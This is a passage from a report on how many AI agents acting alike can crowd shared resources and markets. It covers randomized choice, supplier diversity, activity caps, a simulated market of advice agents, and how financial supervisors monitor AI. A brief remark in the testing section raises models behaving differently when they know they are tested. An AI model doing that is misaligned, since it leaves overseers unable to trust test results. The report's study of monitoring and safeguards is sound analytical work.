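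Ilami and Heydari also compared four ways of arranging 40 links. In the bar game and both contribution games, two tightly linked clusters joined by a narrow bridge performed worst, scoring 13–33% below the best arrangement. The researchers suggest that bad habits became established within each cluster. Dividing agents into groups carries a risk, because each group can synchronize internally if its members watch one another.

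The experiment varied whose actions each copy could see, so it did not test separate prices or messages. It used one small model and one congestion game, and the researchers adjusted the bar's capacity and the instructions beforehand so that attendance would swing. The results might differ with a larger model or without that adjustment.

### Randomized choice

Agents that receive the same signal can still make different choices if each draws its own random number. Suppose electricity prices in five of a night's ten hours are within a penny per kWh of one another, and the other five hours are much more expensive. If each of the 500,000 chargers picks two of the five cheap hours at random, the load in each of those hours is about 1,400 MW, and each owner pays at most 14 pence more for 14 kWh than in the two cheapest hours. For a language model, ordinary code should make the draw, because raising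 the model's temperature did little to separate copies that strongly preferred the same option. The right odds depend on capacity. A coin toss works for choosing between two identical roads, but if 100 people each tossed a coin to decide whether to go to a bar with room for 90, only about 50 would go.

The case for randomizing decisions about people rests on fairness as well as capacity. The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argued in 2022 that when many employers use the same selection rule, they can shut a person out of a whole field of work, and that this harm needs a justification. It can't be justified if the rule is arbitrary, and it may not be justified even if the rule serves employers well. A single employer does not wrong an applicant merely by using a poor rule, because it may have no duty to applicants to pursue its own interests efficiently. Creel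 and Hellman therefore want to break up the uniformity instead of trying to find and remove every arbitrary criterion.

One proposed remedy is to keep several models of similar accuracy and choose one at random for each decision. Suppose two models each recommend nine of the ten best applicants, but one omits Alice and the other omits Juan. If five firms all use the model that omits Juan, none of them interviews him. If each firm picks one of the two models at random, the chance that none interviews him falls to 1 in 32. Each selection is still justified, because a competent model recommended the applicant. Random choice does not help an applicant whom both models omit.

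Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, add an argument from the philosopher John Broome. When several people have a claim to something that only one can receive, the losers' claims do not disappear. If two patients who need a kidney have equally strong claims, giving it to one of them without a lottery overrides the other's claim. Broome thinks it would be odd if a patient with a slightly weaker claim had no chance. He proposes a weighted lottery that gives everyone with a claim a chance, and a better chance to those with stronger claims.

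Uncertainty in a model's rankings strengthens the argument for spreading decisions. A model that ranks one patient just above another may have too little data to tell them apart, but a fixed cutoff applies the ranking as if it were certain. If many institutions use the same ranking, they repeat any mistake for the same person.

Brad Hooker, another philosopher, objected that a weighted lottery can be very unfair when claims differ greatly. If one patient would die without a medicine and another would only lose a finger, the second might still win. Jain and colleagues respond with a partial lottery. With 1,000 applicants for 250 places, they would give 125 places to the strongest candidates and hold a weighted lottery among the next 250 for the other 125. Applicants far below the cutoff would still be rejected everywhere.

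In a simulation where a quarter of applicants received a place, this partial lottery reduced the expected share of successful choices by about 2 percentage points. With more than two institutions, it led to a drop of more than 20% in the share of people whom every institution rejected. Jain and colleagues also used Swiss records to select unemployed people for assistance, aiming to find those who would otherwise be out of work for at least a year. Choosing the quarter with the highest predicted risk was correct 63.3% of the time on average, and a partial lottery lowered this by 0.8 points.

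The researchers lost even less accuracy when they limited the lottery to people for whom the models' rankings differed. They trained 11 versions of a model on random halves of the data and gave a place to everyone whom all 11 ranked in the top quarter. They assigned the remaining places by a lottery weighted by how many versions had ranked each person in the top quarter. For one type of model, this assigned 32% of places by lottery and lowered accuracy from 64.3% to 64.1%. Randomizing to the same extent around the cutoff lowered it to 63.7%.

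The main objection to a lottery is that like cases should be treated alike, and a lottery can give two identical applicants different results. Creel and Hellman reply that people are alike only in relation to some purpose. A rule that treats equally good workers differently serves the employer's purpose less well than it could, but they do not think this wrongs the applicant. Broome's argument also allows the reply that a lottery treats equal claimants alike by giving them the same chance when they cannot have the same result.

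Neither reply justifies randomness when there is enough for everyone who qualifies. Two people with identical claims to a benefit set by law should both receive it. Jain and colleagues also exclude criminal justice, because a court judges each defendant on the evidence, not by comparison with others. When goods are scarce, a lottery changes who misses out but doesn't create more places. If institutions draw independently, it also makes the same person less likely to miss out everywhere.

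### Models from different suppliers

Buying equipment from several manufacturers protects a grid only if the equipment differs in the feature that fails. In the Blue Cut fire, inverters paused together partly because their manufacturers had copied the same default from one standard. Language models from different companies have overlapping training data and correlated errors, so changing supplier may add less independence than expected. It may do even less to reduce crowding, because two good programs from different companies will both find the cheapest hour, and they will agree more often as they improve.

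*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) examines mathematically when a developer with one dataset can train several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same case. The answer depends on whether an error comes from random choices during training or from gaps in the data.

Suppose one person in 1,000 belongs to a group that needs different treatment, and a developer collects 1,000 random records. The chance that none of them comes from that group is 37%. If none does, every model trained on those records may misjudge the group's members, however many models the developer trains. With 2,000 records, the chance of missing the group falls to 13.5%, and with 5,000 it falls to 0.7%. Cohen and colleagues prove that no training method can avoid this need for more data in the worst case. The dataset has to grow in proportion to log(1/γ) to reduce the chance of joint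 failure on such a case to γ.

When errors come from randomness in training, repeated training on the same data can help. The proof uses a property called pointwise replicability. A developer trains a program on two different samples but uses the same random seed both times. The program has this property to degree ρ if, on any given case, the two resulting models disagree with probability at most ρ. Let q be the chance that a single model is wrong on the case, with q below one half. If the developer trains k models on one sample with fresh seeds, then

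chance that all k are wrong ≤ (2q + √ρ)ᵏ.

This limit holds for at least a fraction 1 − √ρ of possible samples. With q = 0.1, ρ = 0.01 and five models, the chance of joint failure is at most 0.24% for at least 90% of samples. The limit may not hold for the remaining samples, which could still account for most of the joint failures.

Training methods that give repeatable results can help developers make models that differ. The result depends mainly on the seed and hardly on the sample, so a new seed gives the developer a nearly independent attempt. But these methods need much more data. Cohen and colleagues recommend training each model on a separate sample instead, unless the developer needs repeatable results for another reason. Three models that each have a 10% chance of error on a case would then all fail on it with a probability of 0.1%.

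Training agents separately gives less protection against simultaneous failure if they share a pretrained model. Suppose one base model in ten always fails on a certain kind of case and the others never do. The chance that three applications all fail on such a case would be 0.1% if their base models were trained independently, but 10% if they shared one base model. Further tuning with new random seeds generally can't fix this kind of failure.

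The proofs cover programs that answer yes-or-no questions with a fixed correct answer, so they do not measure how similar today's language models are. They do suggest that a buyer should ask whether a new supplier trained on data that the first supplier did not have, because such data gives the strongest protection against a shared gap. Changing suppliers also changes the seed and usually the tuning, but these changes protect less. If the second model is less accurate, the buyer gives up some accuracy for this protection. A hospital that uses two models also needs a rule for cases where they disagree.

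### Matching remedies to harms

| Remedy | Crowding in time | Crowding on one option | Common error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random delay or jitter | Softens sudden steps; lowers the peak only if the starts are spread over longer than the task takes | No effect | Does not correct it, but gives people time to intervene |
| Groups switched in turn, staged updates | A timetable lowers the peak if groups finish before too many others start | Little effect unless groups use the option at different times | Limits the reach of a faulty update if the fault appears early |
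| Different thresholds and limits | Helps if one response does not trigger the next | Helps only if the setting affects the choice | Little effect on a shared misreading |
| Different signals | Helps if each group receives a different time | Helps if group sizes match the capacity of each option | Contains a false message sent to one group, but not a bias in the model |
| Randomized choice | Helps if agents choose among time slots | Helps if the odds match capacity and the draws are independent | Spreads mistakes over more people without correcting the model |
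| Different models | Little effect if all find the same best time | Little effect if all prefer the same option | Helps to the extent that their errors differ |

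## Measuring correlation and limiting its effects

A grid operator can't reprogram the devices its customers own, so when their demand moves together, it manages their combined effect on the grid. It measures demand and frequency continuously, limits how fast some large plants and cables to other countries may change their output, and holds reserves against a sudden loss of supply. If the reserves run out, it disconnects some customers in a planned order to keep the rest supplied. In Great Britain, automatic relays start disconnecting districts when the frequency falls to 48.8 Hz, as happened in August 2019.

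The operator can do all this without knowing why demand moved or which devices run the same program. The same ability would be useful with AI agents, whose reasons for acting are hard to establish quickly. But for AI agents, the information and powers that a grid operator combines are divided among several organizations.

| Organization | What it can see | What it can limit | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
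| Model provider | Requests to its hosted models | Request rates and model versions | Most of the resulting payments or trades, and copies that run elsewhere |
| Platform that runs the agents | Its own agents' actions | Their timing, size and permissions | Agents on other platforms |
| Exchange or other shared service | Everything that reaches it | The rate of orders or requests | Which of them come from copies of one model |
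| Regulator | What firms must report | All the firms it supervises | Events that are over before the reports arrive |

### Caps, reserves and planned cuts for AI agents

A platform can cap how fast its agents' total activity rises. Suppose its refund assistants normally pay 1,000 claims an hour, and a forged notice would raise this to 10,000. If the cap limits growth to 10% an hour, the assistants pay 1,100 claims in the first hour and 1,210 in the second, which gives staff time to find the forgery. The cap would also delay honest claims after a real wave of canceled flights.

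The platform then needs people to check the claims it has held back. Nagaraj and Lee point out that an attacker can time the trigger for a period of market stress, when reviewers have the least time to spare. A reserve of reviewers that is adequate for an ordinary busy day may therefore fail during an attack.

If the reserve is too small, the platform has to stop some work. A hospital that loses its model provider could stop drafting newsletters first and keep passing on urgent test results. It should also restart the agents in groups, because each will have a backlog to clear, just as freezers all have to cool down again after a power cut.

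Stopping every agent at once can itself do damage. In the flash crash of 2010, many firms' automatic pauses removed buyers that the market needed. A kill switch for trading agents would also stop agents that were about to buy, along with those selling. A participation breaker is a milder measure that limits the agents' share of trading once their combined orders pass a threshold and lets the rest of the market continue.

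### A simulated market of advice agents

In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026), independent researcher Saurabh Kohli tested such a breaker and several other remedies in a simulated market where AI agents manage their clients' savings. The paper has not been peer reviewed. His agents follow programmed rules and are not language models, but he based the similarity of their views on measurements of real models, including those by Ross and colleagues.

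The market contains shares in 20 large American companies. Kohli drew their underlying returns from real records for 1990 to 2022, in blocks averaging 20 days, and let the agents' orders push prices away from the path set by those returns. Four times as much selling moves a price only twice as far, in line with a pattern researchers have found in real markets.

Each agent runs on one provider's model. Of the variation in agents' views, 40% is particular to the client and 60% comes from the model, and 48% of the model's part is common to all models. One provider had 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026. With shares as uneven as that, two clients picked at random use the same provider 66% of the time, so the correlation between their views is

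0.6 × (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66) = 0.49.

The formula for the effective number of independent agents then gives about 2.0 independent investors, however many clients there are. Providers' market shares are more even among business customers, and using those shares raises the figure to 2.7. Perfect diversity of providers would raise it only to 3.5. Chatbot use is a rough guide to which providers advise investors, but the result doesn't depend heavily on it.

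The agents also run automatic risk checks every day. Half of the agents have a volatility target and reduce a client's shares when prices swing too widely. A client with 60% of her money in shares has a target of 12% a year, so if the estimated volatility of her portfolio reaches 24%, the agent halves her shares. Three in ten agents have a drawdown control and halve a client's shares once the portfolio has fallen more than 15% from its peak.

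Kohli measured how much the agents lowered the share index over five-day periods. The fall exceeded in only 1% of these periods, called tail selling, rose from 0.62% when the agents managed 1% of the market to 1.41% when they managed 5% and 2.16% when they managed 15%. The index's annual volatility barely changed, from 19.5% with no agents to 19.7% when they managed 15% of the market, so a supervisor who watched only volatility would miss the risk.

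Tail selling did not rise when more clients used the same provider. If a model rates banks above oil companies, its clients buy bank shares and sell oil shares, and the index hardly moves. But the risk rules make clients sell all their shares at the same time. Agents that checked risk daily and traded at once produced 1.5 to 1.9 times as much tail selling as a service with the same views that reviewed each client once every 21 trading days on a staggered schedule. The size of that difference is uncertain, since the ratio at a 5% share was 1.82, plus or minus 0.79.

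The result also depends on what the models disagree about. Most views in the simulation favor some shares over others, but concentration would matter a great deal if a widely used model advised all its clients to leave the stock market. Kohli shows this in another experiment, in which false information made agents too pessimistic about future returns for five days. In a market where one provider served 80% of the agents, the index fell by 1.05% when the false information reached only that provider. In a market with ten equal providers, it fell by 0.19% when the information reached one of them. When the information reached every provider, the index fell by about 1.2 to 1.3% in both markets. Diversity among providers therefore limited the damage from one compromised provider but did not protect against false information from a source they all shared.

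### Which remedies reduced the selling

Kohli compared each remedy with the same market without it, using identical underlying returns, clients and views. This matters because results vary considerably between runs. Tail selling in his standard market was 1.41% in one set of runs and 1.95% in another.

| Change to the standard market | Change in tail selling, with 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Ten providers of equal size | 0% (±5) |
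| More personal advice | +6% (±3) |
| Strong random noise in each agent's views | +12% (±4) |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% (±6) |
| Participation breaker | −35% (±4) |
| Dispersed settings for the risk rules | −52% (±6) |
| The last three together | −63% (±4) |

Noise backfired because it prompted agents to make extra trades without changing the rules that made them sell together. Clients' portfolios turned over more than 11 times a year instead of about once, which cost them the equivalent of 2.3 percentage points of return a year. The coin toss worked on the two roads because it replaced the decision that caused the crowding, whereas the noise here changed a different decision.

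Dispersing the settings helped most with volatility targets, and much of this is due to how Kohli set them. He made each target proportional to the client's holding of shares, which gave all the agents the same threshold for selling. A client with 30% in shares has a target of 6%, and one with 90% has a target of 18%, but both agents start to sell when the volatility of shares themselves passes 20%. In a market where every agent had a volatility target, dispersion reduced tail selling by 65%, and spreading trades over five days reduced it by 19%.

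Drawdown controls were already dispersed because clients held different proportions of shares. A portfolio with 90% in shares loses 15% of its value when share prices fall by about 17%, while one with 30% in shares loses that much only when they fall by 50%. Adding more dispersion to these controls made no clear difference, but slower trading cut tail selling by 34%. Kohli's simplified theory had suggested the opposite, so a platform would need to test a remedy on its own rules before relying on it. If real platforms already use varied volatility targets, they also have less to gain from dispersion than the simulation suggests.

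The participation breaker in the table triggered when the agents' combined trading reached 20% of a day's volume, and then capped it at 10%. Used alone, it was active on 14.6% of days. A tighter version cut tail selling by 59% but restricted trading on more than half of all days. When combined with dispersed settings and slower trading, the breaker was active on only 0.7% of days, because the agents' combined trading rarely reached the threshold.

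The three remedies together cut tail selling by 59 to 70% under 14 alternative sets of assumptions, with no measurable cost to clients. Kohli also added the agents to a replay of the 2020 crash, in which the 20 shares fell by 39.7%. With 10% of the market, the agents deepened the fall by 8.6 percentage points, or by 2.5 points with the remedies. They did not deepen the slower falls of 2008 and 2022, when they sold early and bought back before the lowest point. The model leaves out professional traders who anticipate the agents' orders, and such traders could make a real crash milder or worse.

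### Estimating correlation from totals

No platform can see whether its agents move with those of its competitors, and none can hand over its clients' trades. Kohli shows that a supervisor can estimate the correlation from daily totals alone. Each platform divides every client's net trade by that client's typical trade, which gives a score that averages zero and has a variance of 1. It then adds up the scores. If S is the sum over all N clients on all platforms, and r is the average correlation between clients, then

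average of S² = N + N(N − 1)r, and effective number = N² / (average of S²).

The scores of 10,000 independent clients mostly cancel, so on a typical day they add up to about 100 in either direction. If the typical total S is instead 2,000, the average of S² is 4 million. The effective number is then 100 million divided by 4 million, or 25, and r is about 0.04.

The platforms can hide even their own totals. Two platforms agree on a secret random number, which one adds to its total and the other subtracts. Neither figure reveals anything by itself, but the secret number cancels when the supervisor adds the two figures. The system also adds random noise to the final sum so that nobody can work out a single client's trades from it. This noise raises the average of S² by the variance of the noise, which the supervisor knows and subtracts. In the example, noise with a standard deviation of 500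 raises the average from 4 million to 4.25 million, so the supervisor subtracts 250,000.

In Kohli's tests, the strictest privacy setting changed the estimate by 0.2% with 100,000 clients and by 0.002% with 10 million. A breaker is more sensitive to the noise because it acts on a single day's total. With 100,000 clients, the noise from the strictest setting made the breaker active on an additional 23% of days, but with 10 million it worked as well as one that used exact figures. Kohli's analysis assumes that everyone follows the protocol and does not cover platforms that collude with whoever combines the totals.

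The length of the record limits accuracy more than the privacy noise does. If days are independent, the estimate has a typical relative error of √(2/T) after T days, which is 26% for 30 days and 9% for 250. A record of calm days also won't show correlation that appears only after a trigger absent from those days, as with the chargers that synchronized one hour in a thousand.

### Why the size of the swings matters more

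Even an exact correlation says little about how much the agents will sell. Two markets can each have one dominant provider and the same correlation between clients, although in one the agents manage 1% of all shares and in the other 15%. Kohli therefore built an index from the agents' total trading:

index = price impact × market volatility × √(typical daily swing in the agents' net trading) / (1 − loop gain).

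The divisor has the same role as in the formula for crowded selling. Kohli estimates the loop gain from how strongly the agents' trading follows the previous day's prices and how strongly prices follow that trading.

He tested the index on 240 simulated markets with randomly chosen settings. He calculated it from the first half of each market's five years and used it to forecast tail selling in the second half. He fitted the forecast on 160 markets and checked it on the other 80. The table gives R² for those 80, where 1 is a perfect forecast and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

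| Measure from the first half | R² for tail selling in the second half |
|---|---|
| Kohli's index | 0.56 |
| Typical swing in the agents' trading alone | 0.35 |
| Agents' share of the market | 0.23 |
| Correlation between agents' views | 0.12 |
| Correlation between agents' trades | 0.01 |
| Concentration of providers | −0.01 |

The index did better because it includes how much the agents trade and how far that trading moves prices. Provider concentration includes neither and doesn't reflect the risk rules that cause the selling. Leaving out the loop gain made no difference, probably because the gain was small in nearly all of these markets.

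The forecast was still off by 0.39 percentage points on average, compared with typical tail selling of 0.87%. The formula was also based on the same model, with the same square-root law, that generated the test markets. Nobody has tested the index on real trading by AI agents, which does not yet exist at this scale.

For agents that don't trade, the simplest equivalent is to record how much their total activity varies and compare that with the spare capacity of the resources they share. A website's owner needs to know whether agents might send 50,000 requests in a minute, and can't tell that from a low average correlation.

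### Testing a population before release

Developers can look for a shared response before they release a policy, but only if they test many copies together. *Liquidity-Based Audit of Algorithmic Trading Strategies* (2026) proves that trading agents can each pass an individual audit and still be fragile as a group, because the harm from a common response grows with the square of the number of agents.

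A population test would start with several hundred copies, set up with the instructions, tools and histories that customers would give them. The tester sends all of them the same signal at the same moment, such as a price drop or a news report, and records their total effect on a simulated shared resource. In a second run, each copy gets a different, unrelated signal. If the total swings much more widely in the first run, the shared signal is the cause. A third run, in which each copy chooses at random, gives a baseline. In the two-road example, a baseline of this kind showed that the warned copies did far worse than a coin toss.

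The precision of the estimate depends more on the number of signals than on the number of copies. A test with 1,000 copies and five news reports contains five observations of the shared response. By the formula above, its estimate of the correlation would have a typical error of 63%. With 200 reports, the error would fall to 10%. The tester should also vary the proportion of the resource's users that are copies, because crowding may begin only above a threshold.

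Random signals will miss rare triggers, so testers have to create those deliberately, such as a forged notice, a failed data feed, a power cut, or an unanswered request for human help. They should first bring the copies into similar internal states, as a long period of high prices did with the home batteries.

The tester should report harm separately for each group of users, because an overall average can hide who is harmed, as it did when people and agents shared the two roads.

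Researchers have begun to build parts of such tests for finance. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) describes feeding the measured decisions of language models into a simulated market to find how many correlated agents it takes to cause a crash. The study also tested controls required by market rules and found that none of the academic trading systems it rated included them. As of June 2026, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, was working with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank on *Project Logos* (2026), which observes language models as portfolio managers in a simulated market. BIS planned to compare them with fixed-rule agents, identify what makes their behavior correlated, and test interventions.

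Passing a test has limited value if models behave differently when they are being tested. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, raised this problem in a speech that month. Developers therefore also need to keep measuring the total after release.

### What financial supervisors monitor

Supervisors have only just begun to collect the information that such monitoring needs. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) reports a survey of its members that received 28 responses, one from an international organization and the rest from authorities in 19 jurisdictions. Most respondents collected data on the use of AI, but few collected data on correlated markets. Fewer than half collected monitoring data every year, and none collected it more often.

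Direct measures, such as stress tests or records of how AI models interact, were not yet available. The Financial Stability Board, whose recommendations don't bind its members, suggests substitutes, including the number of firms that use each popular model, statistical links between AI use and price movements, and how much autonomy models have in important markets. In Kohli's simulation, counting firms per model would help a supervisor estimate the damage from one compromised provider but not the risk of market-wide selling. Information on autonomy could be more useful for estimating that risk if it included the rules that make agents sell. The board also mentions a working paper that found links between ChatGPT outages and trading volume, price swings and trading costs. Outages let researchers observe what changes when many investors lose the same tool at once.

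The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority survey firms on AI every two years. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) gives results from the October 2026 edition. About 80% of respondents to the full survey used agents to support decisions that people still controlled, 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. These figures don't measure how much money the agents control or whether the agents would sell at the same time.

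In March 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the whole financial system, asked for further work on agents in payments and markets (*Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*, 2026). By November it still considered agents' use limited in the most important financial functions, but it wanted safeguards to increase as agents gained authority. According to Business Quarter, the committee was concerned that agents responding to similar information could speed up withdrawals of deposits and investments even when each agent works as intended.

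Parliament's Treasury Committee had pressed for stress tests designed for AI. It also wanted the government to place the major AI and cloud companies under the oversight regime for critical suppliers by the end of 2026. The regime would let regulators oversee a model provider whose failure could threaten the financial system. Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, replied that the Bank was preparing AI scenarios and simulating herding among trading agents. The government had not yet placed any company under the regime.

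Exchanges already have circuit breakers that apply to all trading, but a breaker aimed at AI agents is still only an idea. Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*, asked whether the financial system can observe and contain what agents do, and said the joint simulations could explore whether markets need guardrails similar to circuit breakers or kill switches. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, wrote in September 2026 that regulation was not the right place to start. He put "understanding, testing and establishing credible points of intervention" first, according to The Straits Times' *AI valuations could see ‘sharper correction’, Bank of England warns*.
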